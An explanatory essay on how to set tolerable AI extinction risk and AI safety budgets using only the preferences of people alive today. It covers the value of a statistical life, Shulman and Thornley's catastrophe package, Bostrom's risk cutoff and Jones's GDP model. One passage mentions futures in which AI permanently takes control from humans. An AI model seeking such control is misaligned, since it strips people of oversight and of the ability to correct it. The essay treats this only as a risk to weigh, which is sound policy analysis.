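# Setting Tolerable AI Risk by the Preferences of People Alive Today

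## What it means to set AI risk policy by the preferences of people alive today

Advanced AI may bring cures for disease, faster economic growth and perhaps far longer lives, but many researchers also think it could cause human extinction. Deciding how much of that danger to accept requires putting a value on what extinction would destroy. Much of the writing on the subject bases that value on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future, including whether future people exist, matter greatly for what to do now. In a smaller body of work, economists and philosophers leave future generations out. They calibrate to the living, which means they choose a model's values (the worth of a life, the discount rate, the attitude to risk) using only the preferences of people alive today.

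Analyses that count only people alive today still disagree about how much AI risk to tolerate. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should do far more about nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters "even if future generations do not matter at all". The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that in most scenarios a country could justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even with no weight on future generations. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would raise the life expectancy of people alive today as long as the chance that it kills everyone stays below 97%.

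One camp asks for large safety budgets while the other will tolerate a large chance of extinction, partly because they are answering different questions. The rest of the gap comes from how much living people would gain from AI that works, and how much they would want it.

### Why count only the living

Some philosophers hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only through its effect on people who exist regardless of what we choose. On this view, extinction is a disaster only for the eight billion or so people who die in it. Descendants who never come to exist lose nothing. Bostrom contrasts this with an impersonal perspective, which also gives weight to people whose existence depends on our choices. He uses the person-affecting view as one way to analyze the question and leaves the impersonal one for future work, so a reader can reject the person-affecting view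 and still learn something from the calculation.

Another reason to set policy by present people's preferences is democratic legitimacy. Governments answer to present citizens, and Shulman and Thornley argue that those citizens would not accept extreme sacrifices for people who may never exist. Someone can accept this argument and still personally believe that future generations matter enormously.

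Economists mostly try to infer values from what people do and say instead of prescribing them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) takes this approach in *Mortality Risk Valuation*, which defines the benefits of a policy as whatever the affected individuals would be willing to pay for it. The data cover only living people, because no one else can take jobs, buy smoke detectors or answer surveys.

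These reasons usually lead to the same conclusions, but they can differ when people care about posterity. Suppose a woman would give up $500 a year to make it more likely that humanity has descendants. On a strict person-affecting view, the analyst can ignore the $500, except insofar as her own life goes worse when her hopes fail. On a democratic or economic view, the analyst must count it, because it is as much her preference as her wish not to die. "Only the living count" can therefore mean that only living people's welfare counts, or that only their preferences do.

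The reasons also apply to different groups of people. A person-affecting ethic covers everyone alive, so Bostrom uses world averages. Life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30, and he rounds the difference to 40 remaining years. A government that answers to its own voters serves a smaller group, and the dollar figures in Jones's paper are for the United States.

### The value of a statistical life

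The standard measure of such preferences is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount a group will pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. On average, one of them would die without the payment. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent that expected death, so their VSL is $10 million. Equivalently, the VSL is willingness to pay (the most money people would give up for a stated benefit) divided by the reduction in risk, here $1,000 / 0.0001.

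The VSL is a rate that economists measure on small risks, not the price of a particular person's life. EPA stresses that it does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent a certain death, and EPA's own rules typically cut a person's yearly risk by no more than 1 in 1,000. Jones applies the rate to AI by multiplying $10 million by a 1% risk of death, which gives $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. A 1% risk is already ten times the top of EPA's range. The same multiplication for a 50% risk gives $5 million, which hardly anyone could pay. The VSL therefore looks like a fair guide to the value of small reductions in AI risk, but a poor one to the value of removing a very large risk all at once.

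Much of the evidence comes from wages. Some jobs are deadlier than others that need similar skills. If workers in a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death earn about $1,000 a year more, after the analyst adjusts for other differences, their choices imply a VSL of $10 million. Purchases of safer cars or bike helmets reveal the same kind of trade. Economists also ask people about such trades directly, in surveys called stated-preference studies. This literature is large. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick 2026) cites a 2025 OECD review that compared 277 studies covering 49 countries. The methods have familiar weaknesses, since workers may misjudge how dangerous a job is and survey respondents spend no real money. They have a further weakness when applied to AI, because a roofer who takes a risk for higher pay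 is risking one death in a world that otherwise carries on. His wage can't show how much he would pay to keep that world going.

Jones's round $10 million is now on the low side of official practice. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives the Department of Health and Human Services' value for 2026 as $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The department starts from a literature review in 2013 dollars and scales the results up for inflation and real income. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) gives $14.2 million for a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The Environmental Protection Agency uses an older default of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts update to the year of the analysis. That default comes from 21 wage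 studies and five surveys.

At the HHS central value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $141,000 per person. The figure is $66,000 at the low value and $215,000 at the high value. This roughly threefold difference is small compared with the disagreement over how likely an AI catastrophe is.

### Changes in official practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent changes concern where agencies apply the VSL more than how they derive it. Robinson, who studies cost-benefit analysis at Harvard, records that in January 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a 2023 update of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to such analysis. HHS now cites the 2003 version.

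A larger break came on January 12, 2026, when EPA announced that it would stop putting dollar values on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). EPA cited uncertainty and said it would leave the values out until it is "confident enough in the modeling". Hubbell and Krupnick quote that passage and reject it, arguing that cost estimates are uncertain too and that no one can compare a benefit without a dollar figure to a cost that has one. In The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat*, the law professor Caroline Cecot adds that mainstream economists have not seriously contested the underlying method.

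EPA's rule covers two air pollutants and has no legal bearing on AI, but its reasoning would also apply to AI. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe rest on much less evidence than estimates of deaths from soot, so an agency that applied the same standard to an AI safety rule would count all of the rule's costs and none of the lives it might save.

The third change is about age. In a Federal Register notice (2026), the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew 2024 guidance that had set the VSL for people under 18 at twice the adult figure, or $26 million, for use in sensitivity analysis. The Commission judged that a handful of surveys was too little evidence and returned to one value for all ages. Agencies have been equally wary of using a lower value for older people since 2003, when EPA's "senior discount" for people over 65 provoked an outcry.

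A single value of a statistical life (VSL) treats the deaths of an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old as equal losses. Most people find that convention acceptable for air pollution. It is inadequate for AI, whose main attraction, on Bostrom's account, is that it might add centuries to a life, so the analyst has to measure losses in years of life.

### From lives to years

HHS already converts the value of a statistical life (VSL) into a value per year of life. It starts with the 40.7 years that a 40-year-old has left on average, discounts the later years, and divides the VSL by the total. Kearsley reports that a 3% discount rate reduces the 40.7 years to 23.1, worth $611,000 each, and a 7% rate reduces them to 13.7, worth $1,030,000 each. Without discounting, each year would be worth about $346,000. The economist W. Kip Viscusi's new estimates from labor-market data put a year at $600,000 to $800,000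 at a 3% rate, and somewhat lower when the fatality rates are adjusted for age, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026). Viscusi also finds that the choice of discount rate strongly affects the result.

Part of a discount rate is pure time preference, which means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. Economists often include other things in the rate, such as the chance of dying before the benefit arrives. Bostrom leaves that chance out because his model accounts for death separately.

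It does so through the mortality hazard, the yearly probability of death from ordinary causes. If the hazard stays constant at m, remaining life expectancy is 1/m years. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of roughly 0.07% a year, and someone who stayed at that rate would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007). Bostrom uses this figure for life expectancy after a successful superintelligence.

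For someone with 40 years left to live, the formula implies a constant hazard of 2.5% a year. That is about three times the share of the world's population that dies annually, since Bostrom's count of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year out of roughly eight billion people. The actual hazard starts low and rises with age. Assuming a constant one simplifies the calculation but overstates the risk of dying in the first few years of waiting for AI.

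If ρ is the yearly rate of pure time preference, a life with constant yearly hazard m is worth 1/(m + ρ) discounted years. When ρ is 3%, the 1,400-year life is worth about 33 discounted years and the 40-year life about 18. Discounting alone reduces the longer life's advantage from 35 to 1 to less than 2 to 1.

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life weighted by how good it is to live. HHS counts its 40-year-old's 40.7 remaining years as 33.6 QALYs because people on average fall short of full health. Bostrom instead gives years after successful AI a higher weight than present years, for example twice as high. Wage studies can't be used to estimate that weight because nobody has yet lived such a year.

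Two more parameters describe how quickly additional amounts of a good thing become less valuable to people. They are easy to confuse because both are called gamma, one in Jones's models and the other in Bostrom's paper.

Curvature over consumption is how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When it is strong, a rich person gains little from a second car but a lot from another year of life, so richer societies want to spend a growing share of income on staying alive. Bostrom credits this point to earlier work by Hall and Jones on health spending.

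Curvature over lifespan is how fast extra years of life lose value as life gets longer. Someone whose preferences have this curvature would choose 40 more years for certain over a coin flip between dying today and living 80 more. The two options would be equally good if there were no curvature and no discounting.

Sharply diminishing utility from consumption is a reason not to risk one's life for riches, but it gives no reason to refuse to risk 40 years of life for 1,400, because the stake and the prize are both years of life. Only diminishing utility from additional years, or a discount rate, reduces the value of the 1,400 years relative to the 40. VSL estimates provide little evidence about either at such lengths, because the people studied were all trading small risks to lives of ordinary length.

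### Paying, going ahead and waiting

To decide how much to spend on lowering the risk, an analyst takes some chance of an AI catastrophe as given and asks what people would give up to reduce it. The answer, in dollars or as a share of GDP, depends on the value of a statistical life (VSL) and on how much each dollar spent reduces the risk. Jones's figure of 1% of GDP is one such answer.

A model of whether to develop advanced AI gives a risk cutoff, the highest one-time probability of extinction at which going ahead is still the better choice. Bostrom's simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. It assumes that people can expect 1,400 more years of life if the launch succeeds and 40 if it never happens. If x is the chance that everyone dies, launching gives the longer expected life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below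 about 97%. This cutoff applies only to the choice between launching now and never launching. Launching at a 50% risk of extinction can be better than never launching and still be a terrible choice if another year of work would halve the risk.

How long to wait before launching advanced AI depends on the rate of safety progress, the fraction by which a year of work lowers the probability that the launch kills everyone. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who would choose a dangerous operation over none, but who may still do well to wait for a better surgeon. In his basic model, the best delay is usually a few years at most, though it is longer when the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow.

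The same preferences can support both accepting a high risk from AI and spending a lot to reduce it. Suppose someone has 40 years left without AI, would have 1,400 if AI went well, and faces a 10% chance that it kills everyone. Going ahead gives them 1,260 expected years instead of 40, so they would choose to go ahead. But lowering the risk from 10% to 9% adds another 14 expected years, more than a third of what they would have without AI, and they should be willing to pay a great deal for that.

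Pausing AI creates a harder conflict than spending on safety, which takes away some of people's consumption. At present death rates, about 62 million people would die during each year of a pause, and a successful AI might have saved some of them. Whether people alive today would accept that for a given drop in risk depends on how much they want the extra centuries of life AI might give them, and on how likely they think they are to get them.

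## The cost-benefit case that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophe

Governments already decide how much to spend on saving lives by estimating how many deaths a policy would prevent, multiplying by the value of a statistical life (VSL), and comparing the result with the cost. Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They find that the United States should fund the whole package, which would cost up to $400 billion over ten years, even if it counts only the benefits to Americans alive today.

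### Why the longtermist argument proves too much

The best-known argument for spending more on these risks is that extinction would be an overwhelming loss, because enormous numbers of people may live after us, their lives will probably be good, and a world with more good lives in it is better. Shulman and Thornley don't try to refute this argument. They object that a government acting on it would demand almost any sacrifice from people now alive for even a minuscule cut in the risk.

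Shulman and Thornley sketch what such a government might do. It could pay researchers large salaries to abandon technologies that carry even a very small risk of extinction. It could build colonies far underground, permanently cut off from the rest of the world, and train the residents to restart civilization. To pay for this, it would raise taxes on consumption and cut Social Security, medical care and parks. Most voters would turn against it. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it going.

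The philosopher Toby Ord, whose risk estimates Shulman and Thornley's chapter relies on, disputed this in comments on its forum version. Ord argued that someone can believe people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits on what a government may force some people to give up for others. Most people who think foreigners matter equally don't conclude that the state should tax its citizens into poverty for them. Ord's own budget advice had been modest. He had suggested raising world spending on existential risks a hundredfold, from under a thousandth of a percent of world output, and perhaps aiming for 1% in the long run. He also disliked the word "unacceptable", because elected leaders may act ahead of public opinion, and we admire the ones who did so over slavery.

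Thornley replied that the chapter criticized only the best-known argument. Gentler versions of longtermism may avoid the overshoot, but they don't specify how much a billion dollars must reduce risk to be worth spending. He kept the word "unacceptable" because he thinks imposing burdens far beyond what citizens are willing to pay would be wrong as well as impractical. Ord seems right that a longtermist needn't overshoot, but a budget office still needs a limit on what to pay for a given reduction in risk, and the VSL provides one.

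### The calculation

The risk figures come mostly from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe (one that permanently destroys humanity's potential) over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics. He separately put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If the three are independent, the chance of escaping them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the chance of at least one is about 17%. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is about 1.85% per decade.

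Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The world's population will stay below 9 billion until 2035, so if one happens before then, each person's chance of dying in it is at least 5/9. After a small allowance for people who die of something else first, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

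Their package consists mostly of things other people had already proposed and costed:

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic defenses from the Biden administration's 2023 budget, extended to a decade | $176.4 billion |
| A Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would watch waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
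| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance research | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

They round this up to $400 billion and suppose that the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death then falls by 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives in expectation across 330 million people. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start of the decade and that all the benefit arrives at the end. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate the White House then prescribed, reduces the benefit to $646 billion.

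Some of that $646 billion benefit would go to children born during the decade. To exclude them, Shulman and Thornley estimate that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people who were already alive in 2025. Because these children have the most years to lose, counting life-years excludes a larger share of the benefit than counting people would. That leaves a benefit of about $517 billion for Americans alive in 2025, against a cost of $400 billion.

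They chose most of these inputs to be unfavorable to the package. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the cut in risk than 0.1, and using it raises the benefits to more than 5 times the cost. Also using the Department of Transportation's central VSL for 2021, $11.8 million, and a 3% discount rate raises the ratio above 20. Taking 80% of that figure, as before, gives about 16 for Americans now alive. The totals also exclude foreigners' lives and the smaller disasters that the same measures would prevent.

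A 0.1-point cut in the risk of catastrophe lowers an American's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 18,000, which is small enough for the value of a statistical life (VSL) to apply. The case is weaker, though, if benefits are measured in years of life rather than lives. At $100,000 per quality-adjusted life year, which is low by US regulators' standards but familiar in medicine, Shulman and Thornley value the same 0.1-point cut at $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At the older threshold of $50,000, the package as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test under their conservative assumptions, though they believe many of its parts would still pass.

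### How much rests on one judgment

The $646 billion benefit depends on the size of the cut in risk, 0.1 percentage points, rather than on the total risk of 17%. The total matters only because it makes a cut of that size more or less believable. Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1-point figure with a thought experiment about a huge set of worlds like ours in 2025, varied to reflect everything we are unsure about. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of these worlds, and they call this a low bar.

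A 0.1-point cut in risk is fairly low, since cutting 0.1 points from 1.85% means preventing about one in eighteen catastrophes. But the cut can't be much smaller on the conservative inputs, because the package needs about 0.08 points to be worth its cost to living Americans. With the central value of a statistical life and a 3% discount rate, it needs only about 0.03. A 0.5-point cut is much more ambitious than it looks, because it requires preventing more than a quarter of the catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley's total leaves out pandemics that kill billions without permanently ruining humanity's prospects, so the true fraction would be somewhat smaller. It is still a lot to expect from a package that spends 94% of its money on biology when most of the estimated risk comes from AI.

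Ord pressed on this in the forum discussion, noting that agencies disapprove of speculative estimates that drive large spending decisions, and that a package that passes on average may contain parts that fail. Suppose, for example, that the AI research accounted for 0.06 of the 0.1 points. The other $310 billion would then buy 0.04 points, worth about $207 billion to living Americans, and on these grounds a sensible government would fund the AI work and drop most of the rest. Thornley answered that each part would plausibly pass on less conservative assumptions, and added the paragraph with the higher ratios to the chapter. He also pointed out that an unbiased speculative estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but an estimate may well be biased when the people choosing it already favor the policy.

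A second argument for the pandemic measures doesn't depend on the thought experiment. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so a program that cut the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion a year the measures cost. AI has no comparable record, and the only evidence that $10 billion of safety research would make a catastrophe less likely is expert judgment about how AI systems fail and whether research can fix those failures.

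Earlier work has the same gap. Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that cost-benefit analysis supports more spending on asteroids, bioterrorism and other extreme risks. He priced extinction by asteroid at $600 trillion by counting 6 billion deaths, doubling that to account for future lives, and valuing each life at a very low $50,000. He then divided actual spending by this loss to find what probability of disaster would justify that spending. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, objected that this compares totals, when the decision depends on what the next dollar achieves. If no available measure can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however terrible the risk is. Shulman and Thornley improve on Posner by costing particular measures, though they too have to guess what those measures achieve.

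Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost-effectiveness of asteroid defense. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes Matheny's finding that the ordinary value of a statistical life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on it, even if humanity were going to die out within a generation anyway. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, Matheny also reported a cost of about $2.50 per life-year saved. Shulman and Thornley criticize Matheny's paper, among others, for counting future people in the benefits and then comparing the result with thresholds that governments set for present people. If governments funded everything that passed such a test, they would spend more than their citizens would accept.

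### What the argument shows for AI alone

AI safety gets at most $10 billion, about 3% of the package. Shulman and Thornley don't separately estimate what it would achieve, but on their figures the spending is justified unless the research is almost useless. If a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is worth $517 billion to living Americans, then $10 billion pays for itself with a cut of about 0.002 points, or 1 in 52,000. Ord's 10% estimate of AI risk for the century works out to about 1.05% per decade, so the research would need to remove roughly one part in 540 of that risk.

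One reason to raise that hurdle is that Ord's 10% covers existential catastrophes, including futures in which AI permanently takes control from humans but leaves most of them alive. Shulman and Thornley's calculation treats each of these catastrophes as killing at least 5 billion people. If only a tenth of AI catastrophes would be that deadly, the research would need to remove about one part in 54 of the deadly risk. The hurdle is lower if AI would kill everyone rather than five-ninths of the people alive, because the benefit of preventing the catastrophe nearly doubles.

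The risk estimates are also old. Shulman and Thornley first posted the chapter in March 2023, and Ord's AI figure combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance that it leads to existential catastrophe. In a 2022 survey that the chapter also cites, machine learning researchers already gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2059. If human-level AI is more likely to arrive in the next decade than at the end of the century, spreading the risk evenly over ten decades puts far too little of it in this one. In the extreme case where human-level AI is certain to arrive within ten years and Ord's 20% is right, the decade's risk from AI is 20% instead of 1%. Researchers' views on the size of the danger have changed less. Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by a minister, cites a later survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimates of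 the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording.

Other forecasters gave much lower numbers. In a 2022 tournament run by what became the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 0.73%. Experts in the field put it at 5%. The blog post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the superforecasters' figures, though it notes that nobody had checked the calculations. At a $7 million VSL and a 3% discount rate, removing one-hundredth of the AI risk up to 2050 is worth $8.4 billion to the United States, counting some people not yet born. To justify its cost, a $10 billion program would have to remove about 1.2% of the risk, a threshold higher than one part in 540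 but still modest.

The case for spending is weaker in the near term. The superforecasters gave AI only a 0.01% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2030, so removing a hundredth of that risk is worth about $0.2 billion, and spending $10 billion would be justified only if it removed about half the risk. On those forecasts, AI safety research is worth funding only if it keeps lowering the risk after 2030. Research on aligning AI systems probably would, if it works at all, because later developers can use the results.

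The result also depends on which living people a government counts. Ord observed that Britain has a fifth as many people as the United States and roughly estimated that its VSL is about a fifth as large, which makes the same cut in risk worth about 25 times less to its government. The full package would fail a cost-benefit test there by a wide margin. The AI portion might still pass. At a twenty-fifth of the $646 billion, Britain could justify paying the entire $10 billion by itself if that lowered the risk by about 0.04 percentage points, or 4% of the AI risk in Ord's figures. Counting everyone alive raises the total. The blog post values removing a hundredth of the AI risk up to 2050 at $217 billion worldwide if every life gets the American VSL, though poorer governments use lower values.

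Reducing AI risk protects people everywhere, whoever pays for it, so each country has a reason to let others pay. Shulman and Thornley hope that countries will form a coalition to share the bill. A measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone on their conservative figures, but worthwhile for a coalition. The Australian Treasury lecture adds that a government that prevents a catastrophe has no visible result to point to. The Institute for Law & AI's *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) proposed that the White House office that reviews federal regulations look for measures against catastrophe that the government already has the power to take and that pass a cost-benefit test.

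The calculation doesn't show how much a government should spend on reducing AI risk beyond the first $10 billion. On the conservative values, eliminating the decade's AI risk would be worth about $5.4 trillion to living Americans. The point at which another dollar stops being worth spending lies somewhere between those two figures. Finding it requires an estimate of how the risk falls as spending rises, which Jones models.

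### Whether a longtermist government would do much more

Shulman and Thornley also address longtermists who might think this approach does too little. They argue that a government following cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to the loss of future generations. If so, people who disagree about the value of future lives can support nearly the same policy, and counting only people alive today would leave future generations almost as well protected.

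Shulman and Thornley expect the two governments to start by funding mostly the same things. Both would give high priority to AI safety research and pandemic defenses, because the events most likely to end humanity would also kill billions of people now alive. But Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at 5% and the chance that one permanently ruins humanity's prospects at only 0.1%, so a longtermist would shift money from nuclear risk to AI and biological risks. A longtermist would also build refuges where a few survivors could restart civilization, though these would do almost nothing for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral concern.

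The longtermist government keeps spending after the cost-benefit government stops, and the claim depends on the returns to that extra spending diminishing steeply. The cheap and effective measures have already passed the cost-benefit test, so the remaining ones are expensive and weak. Each measure also reduces the benefit of others. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but whichever came second would remove only a quarter of a point.

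Diminishing returns of this kind are plausible, but they don't guarantee that the two policies nearly coincide. Suppose the risk starts at 10%, cost-benefit analysis justifies a hundredfold increase in spending, and a longtermist government would increase it a hundredfold again. If each tenfold increase removes two-thirds of the remaining risk, the first government reduces it to 1.1% and the second to 0.1%, so the first achieves 90% of the second's reduction. If each tenfold increase removes only a fifth of the remaining risk, they reach 6.4% and 4.1%, and the first achieves about 60% of the second's reduction. Returns per dollar diminish steeply in both cases. The two policies nearly coincide only if early spending eliminates most of the risk, and nobody knows whether it would for AI.

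Low current spending somewhat supports the optimistic case. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the world spends less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic AI risk, and a field that small probably still has cheap opportunities. But their figure relies on Ord's estimate for 2020, and each good project funded since then makes the next $10 billion slightly less valuable.

In another chapter of the same book, *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden argue that standard population models don't give extinction risk special priority over other catastrophes. If they are right, even longtermists have reason to spend on preventing disasters that humanity would survive, which brings their priorities closer to those of a government that uses cost-benefit analysis.

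For AI, a strongly longtermist government and one that counts only the living may disagree more about timing than about budgets. Every measure in Shulman and Thornley's package costs money and none changes the pace of AI development, so their calculation leaves out both the benefits of advanced AI and the harm of waiting for it. They acknowledge that very cautious regulation might deprive living people of technologies, such as cures for diseases, that would improve and extend their lives, and they count this among the burdens of a strong longtermist policy. A government with that policy would accept decades of delay to remove a small remaining risk of extinction, while one that counted only the living would have to weigh that risk against the deaths that would occur during the delay.

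## Jones's estimate of how much national income to spend on AI safety

Shulman and Thornley asked whether a package with a fixed price was worth buying. Deciding how large a safety budget should be also requires knowing how the risk falls as spending rises, and Jones builds a model around that relationship. Jones uses it to recommend spending several percent of GDP a year, even for people who care only about their own lives. Those percentages are higher than the model's assumptions justify, apparently because of a mismatch of units. The method is still useful because it shows what a defensible number would depend on.

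### A choice between consumption and survival

In Jones's model, one representative person stands in for the whole country. The person has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. Some years later AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(x), or doesn't, and then the danger is over for good. Spending more makes δ(x) smaller. A survivor gets the rest of a normal life, worth V, which the person discounts by a factor β because it lies in the future. If u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c, the person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

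u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

The person should keep moving money into safety until the last dollar does equal good in either use. Giving up a dollar of consumption costs u′(c), the satisfaction that dollar would have brought. Adding a dollar to safety lowers the risk by −δ′(x), and βV is what is at stake. At the best level of spending the two are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u′(c) turns this into a formula for s, the share of income that goes to safety:

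s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × (value of remaining life / yearly consumption)

Effectiveness is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01, which means that doubling the budget would lower a 1% risk only to about 0.993%. He takes 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the risk over the next two decades. For the last term, he divides the value of a statistical life (VSL), $10 million, by average US consumption of $56,000 a year, which gives about 180. Multiplying 0.01 × 1% × 180 gives 1.8%, his first estimate of the share of GDP to spend.

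The estimate depends only on the product of the three numbers. In slides from July 2025, Jones reaches the same 1.8% with an effectiveness of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%, which differ from the paper's figures by a factor of ten in opposite directions. Neither pair is based on data about what safety spending achieves.

### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones writes that the question at first seemed too open-ended for standard economics, but that the pandemic suggested a way to approach it. Covid-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans responded by cutting back their economic activity enough to lose nearly 4% of GDP. If people gave up that much to avoid a 0.3% risk, they might give up at least as much to avoid an AI risk that many experts consider larger.

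Jones concedes that the analogy has many limits. The pandemic was short, while his AI budget would run for a decade or more, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to lose. An earlier paper he wrote with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid all Covid deaths, assuming a 0.44% mortality rate. That estimate is what people should be willing to pay given the usual value of life, so it isn't independent evidence that they would pay it.

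The 0.3% is also close to the share of Americans who died despite the precautions, which is different from the share whose deaths the 4% spending prevented. Much of that spending was self-protection. The economist Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, points out that people who stayed home reduced their own risk most. Staying home would not protect anyone from an AI catastrophe that kills everyone. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, adds that the pandemic's deaths and costs were easy to identify, whereas it is unclear what an investment against AI risk would consist of.

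The comparison shows that a rich country can absorb a loss of several percent of GDP to save lives, but it provides little evidence of how much the same money would reduce the risk from AI.

### The calibration and its results

To get precise answers, Jones uses a formula for how risk responds to spending. He assumes that some of the risk cannot be removed at any level of spending, and that the rest shrinks exponentially as spending grows. In his baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction if nobody spends anything on safety, and half of that risk is removable. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, lowering the total risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones states in slides from August 2025. He also assumes that the danger arrives after ten years and that a life is worth $10 million.

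On these assumptions the March 2025 version of the paper recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following:

| Assumption | Recommended share of GDP per year | Extinction risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
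| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

More effective spending can reduce the recommended budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the recommended share of national income falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money is needed to reduce the risk.

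Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The starting risk varied from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the wait from 5 to 20 years. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he raised the maximum starting risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

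Jones grew slightly more cautious about these results. In January 2025 Jones wrote that "it is optimal to invest at least 1% of GDP" in most scenarios. By March, and in the published chapter, Jones wrote that such spending "can be justified".

### When the model recommends spending nothing

The first formula can never recommend zero, because three positive numbers have a positive product. The calibrated model can, because the first dollar removes only a limited amount of risk. If that dollar does more good as consumption, every later dollar does too, and the person should spend nothing. In symbols this happens when u′(y) is greater than −δ′(0) × βV. Jones simplifies the condition to:

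ξ × T × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the number of years until the danger arrives. WTP is the willingness to pay to eliminate all the removable risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP. Jones lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million, because a 40-year-old will have ten fewer years left when the danger arrives. After discounting, this value equals about 120 years of consumption. Multiplying it by the 1% risk, and by the half of that risk that can be removed, gives a WTP of 0.6. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3, so the person should spend.

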